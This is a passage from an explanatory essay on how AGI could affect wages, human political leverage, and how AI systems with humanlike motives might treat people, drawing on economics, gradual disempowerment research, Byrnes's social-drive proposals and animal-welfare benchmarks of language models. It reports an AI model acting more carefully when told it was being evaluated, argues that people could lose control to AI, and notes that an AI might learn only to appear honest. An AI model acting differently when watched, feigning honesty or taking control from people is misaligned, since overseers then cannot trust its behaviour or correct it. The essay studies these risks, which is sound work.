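| Machine | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both cooking and writing reports, but its owner gives up two and a half reports for every meal it cooks. The person gives up only half a report per meal, so the person should cook. If the person and the owner trade one report for each meal, the person gets two reports for an hour's cooking instead of the one they could write in that time. The owner gets two meals for two reports instead of giving up five.

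The principle says nothing about whether the person can live on the proceeds. If a machine hour costs $1 and does ten human hours of report-writing, no employer will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to write reports of the same quality. Cooking pays better, because the machine is only twice as fast. A machine-cooked meal costs 25 cents in labour, so a person who cooks two an hour can earn up to 50 cents. In general,

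highest hourly wage = cost of a machine hour × (human output per hour ÷ machine output per hour)

for whichever job gives the highest result. If the machine hour falls to 10 cents, the cook's limit falls to 5 cents.

The limit can also be high. If computer chips were so scarce that a machine hour cost $1,000, a report-writer could earn up to $100 an hour. The limit doesn't apply to work that customers want a human to do. The key assumptions are therefore that machine hours are cheap and plentiful, and that buyers don't care who does the job.

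Low wages would matter less if machines made everything else cheap. The cook in the example could still buy two meals' worth of cooking with an hour's pay. But the same 50 cents also has to cover the ingredients, which need land and energy, and machines cannot increase the supply of those as easily.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts this into a standard model of the economy. Barnett assumes an AGI that can do physical work too. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K (machines and buildings) and land W:

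Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

AGI that can fully replace workers acts like a huge increase in L. If, for illustration, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a tenfold increase in labour alone would cut wages by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would fall by only 21%, and without land in the model they would not fall at all. If labour and capital both grew a thousandfold, wages would halve, and technology would have to at least double output from the same inputs to keep them from falling.

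In that last case, total output and the landowners' income would both be about 500 times higher. The model predicts enormous wealth alongside falling wages, so what happens to people depends on how much of the wealth reaches them.

Barnett expects technology to raise wages for some time, perhaps for many years after companies widely deploy AGI. But technology cannot improve forever, while land and energy stay scarce. If humans were the only workers, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarcer. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the machines. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People would not necessarily starve if this happened, since they could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

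*AGI will not make labor worthless* takes the optimistic side, but one reader replied that trade fails to provide a decent income even now. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

### How much paid work AI could do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

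The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which is about 99 of the 240 projects and more than 16 times the original record.

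A freelance project is easier to automate than a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

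Employers therefore still needed people in late 2026, including for the physical work that none of these tests covers. But the Remote Labor Index changed quickly in 13 months, which matters to anyone relying on human usefulness as a protection.

### Do people's protections depend on being needed?

Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and help write laws, and companies build AI to serve human customers. If machines did all the work, their owners would still be human and could spend the profits on themselves or share them. People who lost their wages could therefore have more leisure, rather than being doomed like horses that lost their work.

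Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections rest partly on human usefulness. Consumers direct much of the economy because their spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, but most get that money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

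Losses in one area could make losses elsewhere harder to prevent. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits. If the government supports the unemployed, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Businesses and governments would each have reasons to hand over more work to AI, so this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. In its milder form, people are comfortable but have little influence, and in its severe form, they struggle to get necessities.

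The paper compares people in the severe form with cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they cannot understand or control. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because farmers feed cattle so they can sell the meat or milk, and nobody would have the same reason to feed people.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a political version of the argument. It says that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. AGI could weaken both reasons. Drago and Laine compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can pay its bills without educating anyone. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools.

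Oil states show how widely the results can vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for these figures, argue that threats of revolt pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

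Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objects that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea is better, but two countries cannot establish a rule. Every oil state also needs some human workers and soldiers, and nobody has observed a government that needs none.

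The fullest published reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It accepts that wages may vanish but points out that someone will own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, governments can tax that income at more than 50%. The author also asks why the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies, advised by truthful AI, would compete until they lost control themselves. The author guesses that a few people taking most of the power, or a catastrophe from AI with bad goals, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to well-behaved AI. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* reached a similar view.

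The objection is convincing about company heads and presidents. As the notes acknowledge, it is much less reassuring for everyone else. Someone with no savings and no job is in the same position whether a billionaire owns the machines or the machines own themselves.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the expectation of AGI alone could cause major conflict long before it arrives. The revolts that helped end slavery support this, but they hurt owners partly because owners needed enslaved people's labour. If strikes and protests depend on the same leverage, people would do best to use them while employers still need their work.

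### Ownership, law or AI that values people

People who own enough would be able to live off their property without working. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and a 4% return would give each citizen $12,000 a year. Few people elsewhere have a comparable share in anything. Someone also has to enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to defend those rights, and they note that English landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer.

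Law could spread ownership more widely through taxes and public funds. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, but they expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the reason to evade it, and a country that accepts the loss may fall behind one that doesn't.

Drago and Laine would therefore keep people useful for as long as possible. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes tools that help workers instead of replacing them, more democratic institutions, and defences against AI-assisted disasters, which would otherwise give governments more reason to centralise control. In 2025 they thought people had at least a few years before AI could handle vague tasks that depend on context. They accept that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, and hope that by then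 enough people will own and direct parts of the AI economy. Their plan gives people time to establish the other protections, but cannot replace them.

AI that valued people for their own sake would address the dangers more directly. It would keep supplying water to people who could not pay, leave them land for food and weigh the harm that pollution did to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to such a system could be very good for humans, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake.

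This dispute is partly about what it means for AI to be well behaved. An AI that obeys its owner will protect the owner but may help the owner outcompete everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects humans to lose control even if every system does what its user wants, because users will keep giving their systems more power. That danger would be smaller if the systems also cared about people other than their users. Researchers cannot yet reliably give an AI such values, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

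## What does the animal record suggest about an AGI with humanlike motives?

People sometimes protect beings that can do nothing for them in return. Developers might therefore be able to make an AGI that values people by copying whatever causes this in humans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, outlines such an approach in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. But human motives have also led to factory farms, and an AGI that inherited them might treat humans the way humans treat animals.

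### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes studies "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system that would learn much as the human brain does. On his account, one part of the brain learns about the world, while another, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards that shape what a person comes to want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of young birds, which may have reward signals that help them learn to follow the parents that feed them. An AGI's programmers would have to write its rewards themselves. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, Byrnes argues that a capable mind can lack compassion, because high-functioning sociopaths exist. Programmers would have to add compassion deliberately, and he thinks nobody yet knows how.

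Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two human rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant when people we admire think well of us, and it can grow into pride in being honest or kind. Byrnes would include both, because an AGI with sympathy alone might drug everyone into permanent bliss, and pride in respecting people's wishes would push against that. He would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

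The programmers would first give the AGI concepts of human emotions. They would then make sure it applied those concepts when it noticed a person, perhaps by using software that detects faces and speech. Finally, they would connect the resulting thoughts to reward.

### Harari's comparison

The best-known version of this worry comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*. He suggests that anyone who wants to know how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should start with how people treat less intelligent animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine", according to the quotation site Quotewise. In a passage that the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes, he wonders whether people have begun to care about lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one".

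Reviewers disagreed about how literally to take this. The Financial Times' *Planet of the Apps* (2016) asks whether computers will treat us as we treat chickens. spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), a hostile review, says Harari is certain they will and attributes his certainty to his veganism. *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's new book* (2016) describes him as careful not to predict anything and suggests he mainly wants readers to reconsider factory farming. Harari's caveat fits this milder reading better.

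Another review, *Week One*, objects that Harari does not explain why superintelligent beings would follow the human example. That is a fair objection to the general comparison, since an AGI might have motives unlike any animal's. Byrnes's proposal would supply the missing reason, because programmers would be copying some of the motives behind the human example. This suggests a narrower argument:

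1. People have mostly stopped using weaker beings only when stopping became cheap.
2. An AGI with humanlike motives would behave in the same way towards beings weaker than itself.
3. Its restraint towards humans would therefore depend on what restraint cost it.

People could be a burden to an AGI because they use land and energy and because, if left free, they might build a rival AGI.

### Do people spare weaker beings only when it is cheap?

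People sometimes pay to protect the weak, so the claim is at best a generalisation. Britain's costly campaign against slavery is the clearest exception, and Californians' vote to give farm animals more space is a smaller one.

People seldom give up much for animals. Many who disapprove of factory farming still buy its products. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tourists reported concern for animals in surveys but still chose attractions that harmed animals. Byrnes himself remarks that people by and large want animals treated well "when it's costless".

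Unlike farm animals, humans facing an AGI could plead their own case, as enslaved people did. Revolt also helped to end slavery, but it would achieve little against an AGI with overwhelming power.

British abolition also depended on pressure from a committed minority. Byrnes mostly has in mind a single dominant AGI, which would face no such pressure. If it didn't care enough about people to make large sacrifices for them, perhaps nobody else would be strong enough to protect them.

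On the other hand, an AGI that controlled most of the economy might be able to support everyone with a tiny share of its output, so even weak concern for people could be enough for it to do so. But wealth alone would not guarantee restraint, since many people who could easily afford to give up meat still eat it.

### Would a humanlike AGI treat people as people treat animals?

Humans vary too much for "humanlike" motives to determine how an AGI would behave. Only some people care about the feelings of flies, for example. Intelligence doesn't determine it either. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he despises. An AGI would almost certainly fall outside the human range in some respects, because it would be unlikely to grow up in a human body and programmers would probably reproduce only part of the brain's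 social circuitry.

Training would also matter. Byrnes doubts that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough without the right innate drives, and notes that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees at home sometimes suffer terrible injuries. Even an AGI with good drives and a good upbringing would keep learning after it left its makers' supervision. Competition could also encourage companies to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones.

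A more basic weakness of the comparison with animals is that people would design the AGI's instincts, whereas cows did not design human ones. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to care specifically about people, and to let it treat animals well to the extent that people want this. If that worked, the AGI would regard people more as they regard one another than as they regard chickens, so how people treat each other would be a better guide to its behaviour. That record includes slavery, but it is much more encouraging than the record on animals.

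In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains how sympathy can fail even between humans. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and one way to feel better is to help. It is often easier to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not really a person, or actually doing fine. In the meat paradox experiments, people who expected to eat meat played down animals' minds, which fits this account. These alternatives presumably become more tempting as helping gets harder. An AGI with an exact copy of human sympathy might therefore come to think less of people when protecting them became more difficult.

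Designers may not need to copy humans so closely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has an opportunity to do something dangerous. If designers can achieve this without copying humans closely, the record of how humans have treated animals will matter much less.

### How language models treat animals

No brain-like AGI exists to test, but researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh animals' interests. These models learn from human writing, so they offer some evidence about whether human attitudes carry over to machines. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* cites earlier research that found they do, with models showing empathy for dogs and dolphins but dismissing the welfare of pigs and chickens.

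*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 speciesist statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but classified only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur (49%) more often than for meat (28%), as Western societies tend to.

The team also gave seven models moral dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. The models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference for the human when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable than the human. The team tentatively suggests that models value mental capacity rather than species. If an AGI also valued mental capacity, it might rank itself far above people.

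A model's answers may not predict how it acts when given a task. Brazilek and colleagues had ten models act as travel agents in 13 scenarios. In one, a customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it in 64.7% of trials, and the other nine models did so in 19% to 40%.

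These scores look worse than they are, because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A model that booked the bullfight may have been following the customer's wishes. Nobody has yet compared the models with human travel agents. The models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions said the travel company favours experiences that are good for people, animals and places.

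The most relevant test is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models drove simulated tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could run it over without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged its tractor, so the models understood the choice. Some instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the term, while others didn't mention morality.

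| Model | Animals run over with the morality instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The percentages are shares of encounters with an animal. The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran over the animal in 17.8% of encounters when given the morality instruction, but its other result can't be used for comparison because of a problem with its settings.

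The researchers then varied how much fuel swerving used for six models, keeping the morality instruction. When the amount rose from one unit to eight, the share of animals Sonnet 5 ran over rose from 17% to 38.7%. Terra's rate rose by about four percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Four of the six models became significantly more likely to run over animals as swerving used more fuel, which is a small example of restraint that depends on how much it requires giving up.

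However, the instructions mattered far more than the cost of swerving. The morality instruction reduced the rate of running over animals by 61 to almost 100 percentage points in the first six models in the table, which all reason before they answer. Gemini ran over only about 4% of animals when the researchers removed four bullet points about operating the tractor, even though none of them mentioned animals. Some models ran over animals even when swerving was free, so cost cannot have been their only reason.

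Restraint also never required much sacrifice, because the tractors had more fuel than they needed. Terra harvested more corn than any other model while killing only three animals in 30 shifts. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a model would do if restraint required a large sacrifice.

The tests also don't reveal a consistent attitude to animals. Of the four models that took both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the first and worst in the second. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models readily justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals, whereas all nine models in the tractor test ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones. Scores can also be misleading, since models could do well on an earlier test by refusing to engage with the question, according to *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*.

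All of this is very weak evidence about AGI. The models do not have the social rewards that Byrnes wants to build, and none of them had real power over an animal or a person. A model that runs over a simulated opossum might still protect people, because developers try much harder to keep people safe.

### Concern that holds when it is expensive

If restraint does depend on how much must be given up, designers will need an AGI that keeps protecting people even when it could gain a great deal by not doing so. Instructions alone seem a poor way to achieve this, since a few lines about tractors easily weakened a request to be moral. Training may have a deeper effect, but further training can weaken it. *Assert, don't describe* reports that training a Llama model on 100 short passages reduced its regard for animals, even when the passages favoured animal welfare. It also cites research in which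 training a model to be helpful reduced the compassion for animals it had gained from earlier training.

Making sympathy stronger would bring back the danger of an AGI that forces happiness on people. Byrnes thinks there should be a middle setting, where sympathy matters but doesn't overwhelm everything else, but nobody knows where it is. Designers would also have to keep the AGI from relieving its discomfort by thinking less of people.

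Pride might be a steadier motive if it did not depend on other people's power. Byrnes worries that people behave well partly because they fear getting caught, a fear that would not restrain an AGI too powerful to catch. But he also notes that some people care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither would report them. He concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

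Byrnes's best idea for creating those conditions is to start with something the AGI already enjoys, much as a person who loves wine may become proud of knowing about it. An AGI that disliked being confused might come to take pride in honesty. That would be safer than rewarding it for winning people's approval, which could teach it only to seem honest. But an honest AGI could still lack mercy and openly decide that keeping people took too many resources. Byrnes would currently prefer to build a truth-seeking AGI that advises people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He expects even this plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

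Designers would also have to decide which beings the AGI should care about. If it cared only about people and spared animals only as far as people wished, animals would still depend on what people were willing to pay. The risk of making it care about more kinds of beings is that it might, in Byrnes's example, spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

It would be hard to check whether any of this had worked. Researchers can run simulations in which an AGI has to give up more to show restraint, but it might behave better if it knew it was being tested. In the tractor experiment, telling Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation cut the share of animals it ran over from 19% to 10%. A convincing test would be unsafe to run because it would have to give the AGI a real opportunity to gain a great deal at people's expense.
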